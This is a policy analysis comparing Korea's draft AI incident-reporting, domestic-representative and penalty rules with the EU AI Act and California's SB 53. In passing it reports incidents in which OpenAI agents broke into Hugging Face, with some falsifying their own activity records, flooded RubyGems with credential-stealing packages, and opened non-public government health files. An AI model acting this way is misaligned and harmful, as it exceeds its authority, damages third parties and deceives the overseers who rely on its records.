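Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tested them on ten incidents, most of them real events. Using the criteria, they escalated five incidents, assigned a lower-level alert to two and discarded three. They then used the difficult cases to look for weaknesses in the EU and Californian rules.

The researchers found the EU's threshold for harm too vague and California's too high. The EU uses words such as "serious" without giving developers anything to measure in their own data. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets precise figures for casualties and damage, but few incidents will reach them. The researchers give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. California's figures exclude it, and in the EU the developer would have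 to decide whether the harm to health was serious. The researchers did not consider Korea, but under the Draft Notice the breach would probably be reportable because it infringed the users' privacy.

Both Western laws also mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. This is a problem because a developer may see its model give someone useful instructions for making a weapon but have no way of seeing what that person does next. The researchers think only one category in the two laws, California's fourth, on deception, applies without confirmed harm. They prefer the approach of the World Health Organization, whose rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

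Korea's draft shares this weakness, since a risk has to be "actually realized" to count as an incident. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's parameters but had not yet used them, a signatory of the European Code would have to report the theft. In California, the developer would have no duty to report until someone was hurt. In Korea, the developer could argue that the theft had not yet infringed anyone's rights and that no AI had malfunctioned.

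Small harms that add up are another difficulty. According to the study, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people per hour at its peak. One image might count as a moderate harm and millions amount to a severe one, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to assess related incidents together. Korea's definition is broad, and each image arguably infringes somebody's rights, so MSIT might instead receive thousands of reports about one fault unless it lets developers combine them.

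Some harms don't occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer could not say when such a problem began, so a deadline that runs from awareness of an incident is of little use. The researchers propose monitoring for abnormal changes in the rate of such harms instead, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

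Ten incidents are too few to show how often the laws would miss something important, and the same researchers designed the criteria and judged the results. Their examples still establish that the gaps exist, because anyone can check them against the legal definitions.

### The deadlines compared

Article 55 of the EU Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, which vary with the harm and run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

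SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a law enforcement or public safety body.

| | Korea (Draft Notice) | EU (Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) |
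|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 24 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Follow-up | Response after 7 more days | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | Optional |
| Final report | 15 days after the first report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident | None required |
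| Recipient | MSIT | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |

To argue that 24 hours is out of step, BSA cites a different European rule, Article 73 of the EU Act. Its deadlines are 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) has "high-risk AI systems" in its title. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports under Article 73 go to national authorities, while reports about models with systemic risk go to the AI Office under Article 55.

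The mistake changes the comparison less than one might expect, because the Code also uses 2, 10 and 15 days. But BSA leaves out the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, the one most relevant to an AI agent that breaks into somebody's computers. It also overlooks that the binding rule for models sets no fixed deadline, so a developer that took 15 days to report a simple and obvious incident could still be responsible for undue delay.

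### The industry's objections

BSA says it supports a high reporting threshold but finds the Korean definitions too vague. It asks whether an infringement of a person's "body" requires physical injury and how severe an infringement of a fundamental right must be. By contrast, it calls the EU and Californian thresholds "highly specific".

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised the EU's definition of a serious incident because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. Gomez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the fundamental rights category, because a developer would first have to work out which EU obligations protect such rights and what would breach each one.

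BSA has a stronger case on minor errors, where it fears that developers would have to report inaccurate output. Most wrong answers would not qualify even on a literal reading, since a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle infringes nobody's rights. A chatbot's false claim that a named person is a criminal might qualify, because the Korean constitution protects honour. MSIT could exclude most trivial cases by requiring a serious infringement.

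BSA would go much further and limit reports to specified harms such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. This would exclude violations of fundamental rights, which the EU definition includes, so Korea would not require a report if an AI agent read thousands of medical records.

The trade group also says developers cannot tell when the 24 hours begin. A company might suspect an incident on Monday, think it likely on Wednesday and confirm it three weeks later. The Draft Notice refers to becoming "aware" but does not specify which of these stages counts. BSA wants the period to start only once the company has confirmed the incident.

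Under the European Code, a signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. Article 73 works in much the same way for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Korea could adopt that standard. If Korea required a report only after the cause was confirmed, a company could delay reporting by investigating slowly.

BSA's complaint that the draft does not identify who must report is weaker. The Article 32 duties fall only on developers and substantial modifiers, so a hospital that merely used the model would not have to report to MSIT. A developer that did not know about an incident would not be late either, because its 24 hours start when it becomes aware of the incident.

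However, BSA identifies a practical gap. The hospital might be the only one to see that the model had harmed a patient, and neither Article 32 nor the draft, as BSA describes it, requires the hospital to tell the developer. MSIT could ask developers to set up a channel for such reports.

The strongest objection is to the final deadline. BSA argues that 15 days is too short to find the cause of an incident, measure the harm, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a repeat. The Korean draft would require the full explanation by about day 16, while the Code allows up to 60 days after the incident is resolved. Staged reporting does reduce the pressure at the beginning, and Taylor Wessing notes that Article 73 similarly allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one.

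The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face shows how difficult it can be to establish the cause of an incident. The Institute for Law & AI describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Some falsified the records of their own activity, so investigators could hardly trust those records.

BSA proposes that developers submit the final report as soon as practicable, with no fixed deadline, which would make it hard for MSIT to tell when a report was late. A better rule would keep the 15-day deadline, let the developer mark the cause as unknown, and require regular updates until the cause was found. The first report could then stay short. BSA worries that paperwork will divert staff from an ongoing incident, but a few lines stating what happened and whom to call should take little of their time.

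### A real incident under the three laws

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. 김 reports that the government found the disclosure inadequate. In November the government announced plans for a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents.

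Suppose the portal had instead belonged to the government of South Korea, an EU member state or California, and the relevant law covered the model.

In Korea, whether the developer had to report the incident would depend on what was in the files. If they held personal information, the agent probably infringed someone's privacy, so a risk had been realised. If they held only administrative documents, the developer would have had to report only if the breach seriously harmed public safety, which seems unlikely. The developer might also argue that there was no malfunction because the agent's software worked and the portal was poorly protected. MSIT could reply that an agent that opens files without authorisation has gone wrong in a way "similar" to a malfunction.

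In the EU, the breach is harder to fit into the Act's own definition. Nobody died, the portal kept running and no physical property was damaged. Personal files might bring the breach under the fundamental rights category, since EU law protects personal data. Otherwise, the case for reporting rests on the Commission's guidelines and the Code, which OpenAI has signed. The Institute for Law & AI argues that their wording on cybersecurity breaches covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on it.

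Even so, the breach would have to be serious, and neither text defines what that means. OpenAI reported the much larger Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report. The agent did not steal a model's parameters, injure anyone or cause a catastrophe. The fourth category would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and opening files on an outside portal does not meet that test.

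OpenAI's exact date of discovery in August matters for the deadlines, so the table gives the earliest and latest possibilities.

| | Would the incident count? | First report due if discovered on 1 August | First report due if discovered on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, under the Draft Notice | Probably, if the files held personal information | 2 August | 1 September |
| EU, under the Code | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
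| California | Probably not | None (16 August if it had counted) | None (15 September if it had counted) |

A report on 10 September would have missed the Korean deadline by at least nine days and the European one by at least five. If fundamental rights had been the only European ground for reporting, the developer would have had 15 days, and the report would have been on time for an incident discovered on or after 26 August. The same cutoff would have applied in California if SB 53 had covered the incident.

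None of these deadlines covers the time between the event and its discovery, which was at least 44 days. A company that monitors its agents badly can take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. Korea's Article 32 partly addresses this by separately requiring developers to monitor for incidents, so MSIT could treat slow detection as a failure of the monitoring system. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

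It may also be wrong to assume that each law covers the model. The EU and Korean duties might not apply if the agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. In Korea, it is also unclear whether any model meets the law's conditions. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister at MSIT, said in January 2026 that no AI trained with about 10^26 operations yet existed, according to ZDNet Korea. A developer that relied on his statement would have had no reason to report anything to MSIT.

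### Where the Korean draft would be stricter

The Draft Notice would give developers of covered models 24 hours to report any qualifying incident, the shortest general deadline of the three laws. California applies that deadline only to emergencies, and the European Code allows at least two days. Korea would also require a full explanation sooner than the Code does. Under SB 53, a report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state's emergency office cannot use the law to demand a follow-up.

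The Korean deadlines would also be binding, whereas the Code's are voluntary, although developers that ignore them must still meet Article 55. Korea's definition of an incident is wider than both Western ones on some harms, since it has neither California's casualty thresholds nor a clear requirement that an infringement of rights be serious. It is narrower than the Code's on stolen parameters, and narrower than SB 53's on models that deceive their developers without yet harming anyone.

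MSIT replaced the seven-day reporting period in its September 2025 draft with 24 hours, moving away from the European and Californian periods. The Korean rules are therefore not merely a lighter copy of Western ones. The change is in tension with another statement Ryu made in January, that Korea would avoid being the first country to apply any given regulation.

The critics' wider point about Korea's industrial priorities could still be right. No known Korean model is near the compute threshold, so the strict deadlines would place almost no burden on domestic developers for now, while American companies could complain that Korea requires more than California does. On reporting, though, the evidence fits the divergence view better than the view that Korea has adopted Western-style rules that lack force, provided that MSIT keeps these terms in the final notice.

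Changes to American rules may narrow the gap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI wants the state to require developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not it causes harm. Under that rule, the developer in the portal case might have had to file a report in California even if the files contained nothing private, while Korea's draft would probably not have required one.

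## The duty to appoint a representative in Korea

The AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so a foreign company must comply even if it has no office or server in Korea. Article 36 requires a foreign AI business operator with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough. This gives MSIT someone to contact if, for example, a developer in San Francisco misses a 24-hour reporting deadline.

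### Which companies must appoint one

Article 29 of the Enforcement Decree defines "large enough". According to 이수경 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a column by a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, a company has the duty if it meets any one of four criteria:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won;
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
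- it had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- MSIT has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something.

Many English summaries, including one by the law firm Cooley, list only the first three.

The first criterion refers to worldwide revenue, but accounts of the second differ. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) describes it as 10 billion won in domestic sales. 이수경, Cooley and the International Trade Administration describe it as revenue from AI services, without limiting it to Korea. In December 2025, BSA asked the ministry to count only revenue from users in Korea, which also suggests that the draft counted revenue from everywhere. On that reading the threshold of about $6.6 million is low, since a company would earn that much in a year from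 27,500 subscribers worldwide paying $20 a month.

Exchange rates can also decide whether a company must appoint a representative. The International Trade Administration converts the 1 trillion won revenue threshold to $662 million, while Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, converts it to $751 million. A company with revenue of $700 million would exceed the threshold only at the first rate. The rules use the average rate for the previous business year, so a company whose dollar revenue stays flat can still cross the threshold in either direction when that average changes.

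Because the criteria use the previous year's figures, a new company can become popular well before it needs a representative. If a start-up launched a chatbot in January 2027 and immediately had five million daily Korean users, it would not meet the user criterion until 2028, and it could not meet the revenue criteria any earlier.

None of the criteria depends on training compute. An American company that earned 12 billion won last year from a hiring tool built on someone else's model would need a representative, even if it had never trained a model itself. A foreign research laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gave it away might have duties under Article 32, but it would not need a representative if it had little revenue and few daily users.

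ITIF wants Korea to remove the revenue and user thresholds and act only when a system counts as high-impact, regardless of where its provider is. This would still cover the hiring tool but would leave out a developer of high-performance AI whose model nobody used in a sensitive sector, even though Article 36 gives the representative a task under Article 32. The thresholds also have a more modest purpose than ITIF implies, which is to spare small foreign companies the cost of a representative. They do not determine how strictly the law treats a product.

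### What the representative does

The representative has three tasks:

- submitting the results of the safety measures that Article 32 requires;
- asking MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI;
- supporting the measures required for high-impact AI, including by checking that the related documents are accurate and up to date.

이수경 argues that these tasks make the representative more than a mailing address. That is fair for high-impact AI, but for high-performance AI the representative only has to submit the results, because the duty to check documents belongs to the third task. The list also omits incident reports, so the developer's headquarters would have to send them itself unless MSIT treats them as part of the Article 32 results.

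The representative can be a person or a firm with an address in Korea. The Asia Business Daily reported, based on the 2025 draft, that a law firm would qualify. MSIT's help desk does not require Korean nationality but expects the representative to communicate well in Korean. The company must send MSIT the representative's name, address, phone number and email address in an official letter, and publish the same details on its website.

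Cooley describes the representative as "legally responsible" for responding to government inquiries and safety reports. BSA had asked the ministry to make clear that a representative was only a point of contact and would not be liable for the company's conduct. This concern about liability seems largely misplaced. Article 36, as 이수경 describes it, treats the company as the offender if its representative breaks the Act while carrying out its tasks, and does not make the representative liable for the company's conduct.

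### Who has appointed one

When the Act took effect in January 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that OpenAI and Google met the criteria. ZDNet Korea reported on 7 August 2026 that only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and reported the appointment to MSIT. Google had filed an application and was correcting it, while OpenAI had not completed its report. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay and urge them to file.

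People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the large companies did not consider a formal appointment urgent because they had been discussing the Act with the government since before it took effect. They said some companies may also have been waiting because the National Assembly might change the rules. The duty still applies, but a company has little reason to hurry while MSIT is generally deferring fines. A foreign company that has never dealt with the ministry has even less reason to come forward, because MSIT would first have to find out its revenue or number of users.

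Some foreign developers might also argue that they have a place of business in Korea. Anthropic, for example, opened an office in Seoul on 17 June 2026. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the duty depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose headquarters abroad runs it still needs a representative, even if it has a Korean subsidiary. This reading suits the purpose of Article 36, since a subsidiary that only sells subscriptions may have no authority over the model. The wording of the Act supports it less clearly, because it refers to companies without an address or place of business in Korea.

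### How the EU and California reach foreign developers

Article 54 of the EU AI Act contains a similar duty for developers of general-purpose models outside the EU. Before such a developer puts a model on the EU market, it must give a person or firm in the EU a written mandate to act as its authorised representative. This duty applies regardless of revenue or user numbers, so a small company in Busan that sold its own general-purpose model in France would need a representative in the EU. Korea requires a representative only once a foreign company meets one of the Korean criteria.

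The mandate must allow the representative to check that the developer has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties, including those in Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also give the AI Office the information needed to demonstrate compliance if the office makes a reasoned request. The AI Office can raise any compliance question with the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer.

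If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Suppose a representative asked for a model's evaluation results and found that the developer had never run the evaluations. It would have to resign and report this, and the developer would need to find a willing replacement. A representative that depends on the developer's fees may prefer not to look closely, but if it finds a violation, staying silent breaches its own duties.

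Article 54 exempts developers of models released under a free and open-source licence if they publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that released an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would therefore not normally need a representative in the EU. If it trained the next version with 2 × 10^25 operations, it would need one unless it convinced the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. The Korean criteria have no such exemption, although a company that gives its models away is less likely to meet the threshold for AI revenue.

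Korea's version gives the authorities fewer ways to check a developer's compliance. The representative has no duty to keep the developer's safety file for ten years, or to resign and warn MSIT about a violation. If a developer sent its representative an Article 32 filing based on tests it never ran, the representative's task would still be to submit it.

California's SB 53 does not require a representative. It applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, wherever they are. California can manage without a representative because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. California's general company law also requires out-of-state corporations to register before doing business there and to name an agent who can receive court papers. This agent has no AI-related tasks. SB 53 itself adds only that a developer's transparency report must give people a way to contact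 the developer.

These arrangements would work less well against a foreign developer that offered its model online and had no presence in California. The Attorney General would have to serve papers abroad and persuade a court of its jurisdiction. Korea would face this difficulty with nearly every developer that Article 32 might cover, so it has a much stronger reason than California to require a local representative.

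### Earlier Korean rules and their weaknesses

Korea already required foreign companies to appoint domestic agents under its Network Act (which covers online services), Telecommunications Business Act and Personal Information Protection Act. The AI decree's criteria largely follow the privacy criteria, which Prighter's *Scope of Those to Be Designated as Domestic Agents* reproduces in English. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* identifies the AI revenue threshold as the new element. Lee reports that the Fair Trade Commission will apply another version of the requirement to online commerce from 21 January 2027, and that it discussed this with OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu in October 2026.

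| A foreign company needs an agent if it meets one of these | Privacy law | AI Basic Act | E-commerce law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, previous year | 1 trillion won | 1 trillion won | 1 trillion won |
| People in Korea, average over the last three months of the previous year | 1 million whose data it holds | 1 million users a day | 1 million users a month |
| Revenue in the sector, previous year | None | 10 billion won from AI services | None |
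| Trouble with the regulator | The regulator demanded documents and decided that an agent was needed | A fine for ignoring an order | An order to submit material after a violation that harmed consumers or probably will |

The user criteria differ considerably in practice, although they look alike. A chatbot with three million Korean users a month and 400,000 on a typical day would meet the e-commerce criterion but fall well short of the AI criterion.

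Critics have long complained that these agents exist mainly on paper. In January 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that the outside firms Google, Apple and Meta had appointed under the Network Act merely passed on messages. Some companies answered users' questions only through an automated telephone system. The communications regulator had inspected the arrangements since 2022, but it had no legal basis to do so and relied on the companies' cooperation. The person behind malicious YouTube videos targeting the singer Jang Won-young could be identified only through a court in the United States, where Google has its headquarters.

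Legislators responded by trying to bring the agent closer to the company. Since October 2025, an amendment to the privacy law has required a foreign company that has set up a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its agent. Before the change, the privacy regulator found that AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had already done so. It advised 16 others, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to replace the law firms or separate companies they were using. The telecommunications and privacy laws also require the headquarters to supervise its agent, according to 이도경's column on games legislation, *22대 국회 게임법 개정안, 이용자 보호의 방향은?*.

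The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act before the privacy amendment took effect, and Article 36 does not give priority to a company's Korean subsidiary. Days before the Act came into force, the Seoul Shinmun reported fears that AI representatives would do little more than pass messages to headquarters, leaving Korean companies with the full burden of the law. A bill that Cho In-chul and other members introduced in May 2026 would apply the privacy law's solution to AI by requiring companies to give their Korean subsidiary priority as representative, name a contact person who can always be reached and report any change of representative.

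The change would help MSIT deliver an order, because a subsidiary has staff and usually some assets in Korea. It would help MSIT less in understanding a model, because a sales team in Seoul may know no more than an outside law firm about how engineers in California tested it. The bill, as ZDNet Korea describes it, does not require the representative to have access to that information.

### Borrowed or home-grown?

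Article 36 is based more directly on Korean law than on the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Presidential Decree No. 34309 establishing criteria for businesses* dates one version of the criteria for privacy agents to March 2024, three months before the EU adopted its AI Act. The Korean AI rules repeat the privacy law's revenue figure and its three-month reference period. They lack the distinctive parts of the EU Act's Article 54, such as the ten-year retention period, the duty to resign and the open-source exception. A legislature copying the EU would probably have kept some of these.

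European law may still have influenced the older Korean rules. The GDPR has required many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU since May 2018, and Korea's Network Act introduced its domestic agent requirement in March 2019. But Korea could have arrived at the requirement independently, since any government that regulates foreign online services needs someone to contact.

The resemblance between the Korean and European duties is therefore weak evidence that Korea is importing frontier AI rules. Korea set its own terms for foreign companies, as the divergence view predicts, but it reused terms it already applied to privacy rather than designing new ones for frontier developers. The filings up to August 2026 also support the view that similar rules can differ in force, because most of the companies concerned had not yet given MSIT even a representative's name.

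Korea may borrow more from foreign laws when it revises its representative system. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, has commissioned a study of how the system should work, which will compare the rules on agents in other Korean laws with laws in the EU, the United States and China. For high-performance AI, the most useful addition would be the EU's requirement that representatives resign and explain why if they believe the developer is breaching its obligations, provided that Korea also gave them the right to see the developer's test results. MSIT might then learn of a missing or misleading assessment from a representative who had read those results.

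## Penalties, the grace period and the revision of the Korean law

If MSIT did learn that a developer had skipped its risk assessment, it would first have to establish the facts and order the developer to correct the problem. It could fine the developer only for ignoring that order, and the fine would be at most 30 million won (about $20,300). MSIT will not normally open an investigation until at least January 2027.

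### How Korea would punish a breach of Article 32

The AI Basic Act lets MSIT demand documents from a company and send officials to inspect it when the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint. In December 2025 BSA asked the ministry to investigate only when it has reasonable grounds to believe a violation has occurred, so that a complaint alone would not be enough, and to get a court's permission before an on-site inspection.

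If the investigation confirms a breach, MSIT can order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. The Korea Herald reported that the government sees this sequence as a way to encourage compliance, not to punish. Companies face no criminal penalties.

Suppose that in March 2027, after the grace period has ended, MSIT finds that a developer released a covered model without assessing its risks. MSIT orders the developer to assess them and submit the results by June. If the developer obeys, it pays no fine, although people have been using an unassessed model for months. A developer that cares only about fines can therefore put off the assessment until MSIT orders it.

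The Act is stricter about a missing representative in Korea. Lee's overview for the Stimson Center lists failure to register one among the few breaches that lead to a fine by themselves. MSIT could apparently fine a foreign developer sooner for this failure than for not testing its model.

Obeying an order to suspend a service could cost a developer far more than 30 million won, but defying it would again bring only the fine. Even if MSIT could repeat the order and the fine every month, a year of defiance would cost about $244,000. Large companies may still obey, because a public dispute with the ministry could damage their sales in Korea, including sales to the government. That pressure would be weakest against a developer with little business in Korea.

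### The grace period

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced in November 2025 that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. By January, officials had added that they would not carry out fact-finding investigations either. The ministry may still investigate and fine in exceptional cases, such as accidents involving casualties or serious violations of human rights, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"*, a report on the ministry's announcement the day before the Act took effect.

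These exceptions suit Article 32 badly because they apply only after someone has been hurt, and the article is meant to make developers find and reduce risks before that happens. If a developer released a model that it knew could help design a toxin, and had done nothing about the danger, MSIT would normally not act until the toxin had hurt someone.

The duties themselves have applied since 22 January 2026. A developer that should have filed its results in 2026 but has not done so when the grace period ends will still be in breach, and MSIT could then order it to file.

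The grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials said they might extend it. In July 2026 Lee treated an extension as an open question and argued against one, proposing that Korea phase in enforcement with larger penalties. MSIT does not appear to have announced a decision by late November 2026.

MSIT has used the grace period mainly to advise companies, though seldom about frontier models. Its help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, according to 조 (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, an Electronic Times article on companies' continuing confusion. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned whether a system counted as high-impact AI, which leaves 132 for all other subjects, including high-performance AI.

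In October 2026 a policy head at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) called guidance before enforcement "the right order" and said he often cited Korea to other governments, as 심 reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. He said obligations work best when standards and guidance already exist. Korea has only half met that condition for Article 32. Developers had non-binding guidelines from the first day, but MSIT was still consulting on the binding notice seven months later.

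### What a breach could cost in the EU and California

In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach without first ordering it to comply. It can also fine a developer that withholds requested information or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

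These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *AI View* (2026), a round-up of AI rules by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the AI Office had reportedly sent developers of general-purpose models more than 30 requests for information by the beginning of September. No fine against such a developer was publicly known by late November.

Lee compares the Korean fine with a European maximum of €35 million. That figure applies to banned uses of AI, such as manipulative systems, and it also has a higher alternative based on turnover. The 3 per cent ceiling is the right comparison for a breach of the frontier duties.

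California's Attorney General can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on how serious the violation is. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and breaking one's own framework. The penalty provision names only large frontier developers and sets no penalty for smaller ones that neglect their lighter duties.

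The table applies the three ceilings to a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, which earns about $1,585 a second.

| | Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can lead to a penalty | Ignoring an order from MSIT | The breach itself, or obstructing the AI Office | The breach itself |
| Legal maximum | 30 million won | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
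| Maximum for this company | About $20,300 | $1.5 billion | $1 million per violation |
| Time the company needs to earn it | 13 seconds | 11 days | 10½ minutes |
| Penalties possible from | January 2027 at the earliest, apart from exceptional cases | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

The European maximum is about 74,000 times the Korean one. The total penalty in California depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that published no framework, released a model without a transparency report and failed to report an incident might owe $3 million. If a court treated each day without a framework as a separate violation, a year's delay could cost $365 million, a quarter of the European maximum.

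Actual penalties may be far below these maximums because the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. But even one-thousandth of the European ceiling would be $1.5 million, which is more than California could seek for one violation and 74 times the most Korea could impose.

The evidence on penalties clearly supports the view that the three laws are similar in form but differ in strength. It is less clear that Korea set a low maximum fine to spare frontier developers. The same maximum applies to the Act's other duties, including the labelling rules that Korean start-ups must follow, so legislators may have set it mainly with small domestic companies in mind. A maximum based on turnover would have protected those companies without making the fine trivial for the largest companies.

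### Finding a breach in the first place

A large fine deters a developer only if the authority can find out what the developer did. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, demand access to its source code. It can then require the developer to correct a problem.

Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has no comparable right. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test their models. He wants to use diplomacy and new rules to secure access before models are released (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). The institute has tested models from the government's sovereign AI programme, but their developers, unlike OpenAI and Google, depend on government support.

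Kim also stressed that the institute supplies evidence and does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government decide what to do with the evidence. If a foreign developer refused to cooperate, the institute might have little to supply. MSIT could demand the developer's documents once it opened an investigation, but it would be relying on the developer's own account of its tests.

Complaints from the public may help. In November 2026 the institute and MSIT recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers, and the institute plans to open a portal for reports of AI harm, possibly in early 2027. Users can notice when a chatbot gives harmful advice or an agent deletes their files, but they are unlikely to notice that a model's parameters are badly protected or that its developer never tested whether it could assist a weapons programme.

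California's Attorney General has no testing body either, but SB 53 gives outsiders published frameworks to check and protects employees who report dangers.

### Critics on both sides

Korean civil society groups objected to the draft Decree in November 2025, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in its English version of a newspaper article by Sangeun Lee (2025). They made three main complaints:

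- the definition of high-impact AI was too narrow;
- hospitals, employers and banks that use AI to make decisions about people counted as mere users, with no duty to explain what they were doing;
- the government was putting off fines for at least a year.

For example, the groups expected the definition to leave out most surveillance technology. Critics had objected that August when Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, which they saw as a way to monitor workers. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network added that the EU bans some uses of AI, including emotion recognition at work, whereas the Korean Act bans none.

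Only the complaint about fines applies directly to Article 32. A patrol robot would fall outside that article under any definition of high-impact AI, because its software probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train. The groups' wider worry is that the Act exempts most of the AI people encounter. That became more plausible in January, when officials said no domestic service yet counted as high-impact either.

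Others think the Act does too little for victims. According to the Stimson overview, human rights lawyers noted that if a model turned someone's photograph into a sexual image, the Act would at most require a watermark and fine the company for omitting it. Korea has separate criminal laws on sexual deepfakes. Article 32 might also apply if the model were above the threshold, but its penalties would not compensate the person in the photograph.

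Industry groups think the rules came too early. In December 2025, BSA asked for all the duties on companies in Articles 31 to 36 to be suspended, and at least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the Act until 2029. A Startup Alliance survey that month found that 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready for the Act. The survey is a reason to help small companies with the rules on labelling and high-impact AI, but it has little bearing on Article 32, since no known Korean start-up is anywhere near the compute threshold.

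The ministry addressed its reply mainly to industry. At the January briefing, which ZDNet Korea also covered, deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man pointed to the Act's promotional provisions and noted that no model qualified. He described Article 32 as preparation for much more powerful systems, not a restriction on existing technology. He also promised to keep reviewing the law with companies, academics, civil society and the National Assembly.

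This answers the charge of overregulation better than the charge of weakness, because if the duties apply to nobody, they protect nobody while placing no burden on companies. Kim's defence works only if Korea is ready when a qualifying model arrives. By the end of 2026, developers had released several generations of models since that briefing, but Korea's grace period was still in force and its testers had no assured access.

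### The review and the unfinished notice

MSIT launched the AI Basic Act Improvement Working Group in March 2026, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. The ministry said consultations had raised issues needing more discussion or further changes to the Act and its Decree. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test, whether Article 32 should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear the duties. The group does not appear to have published conclusions on any of these questions by late November.

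In its filing of 24 August, BSA asked MSIT to postpone the Draft Notice until the group had finished and then to consult again on a revised version. BSA argued that companies would otherwise prepare assessments and incident procedures for rules that MSIT might soon change. It also thought a binding notice would settle questions that MSIT had given to the group.

The point about wasted work is reasonable if the review ends soon, but BSA gives no end date, so waiting for it could take years. The compute threshold is also a poor reason to wait, because the Decree sets it and the government can change it whether or not the notice is final. A notice is the easiest of these texts to amend, and developers will need to test their models and respond to incidents under almost any threshold. MSIT could issue the parts on testing and incidents now and leave the disputed rules on modified models until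 the group reports.

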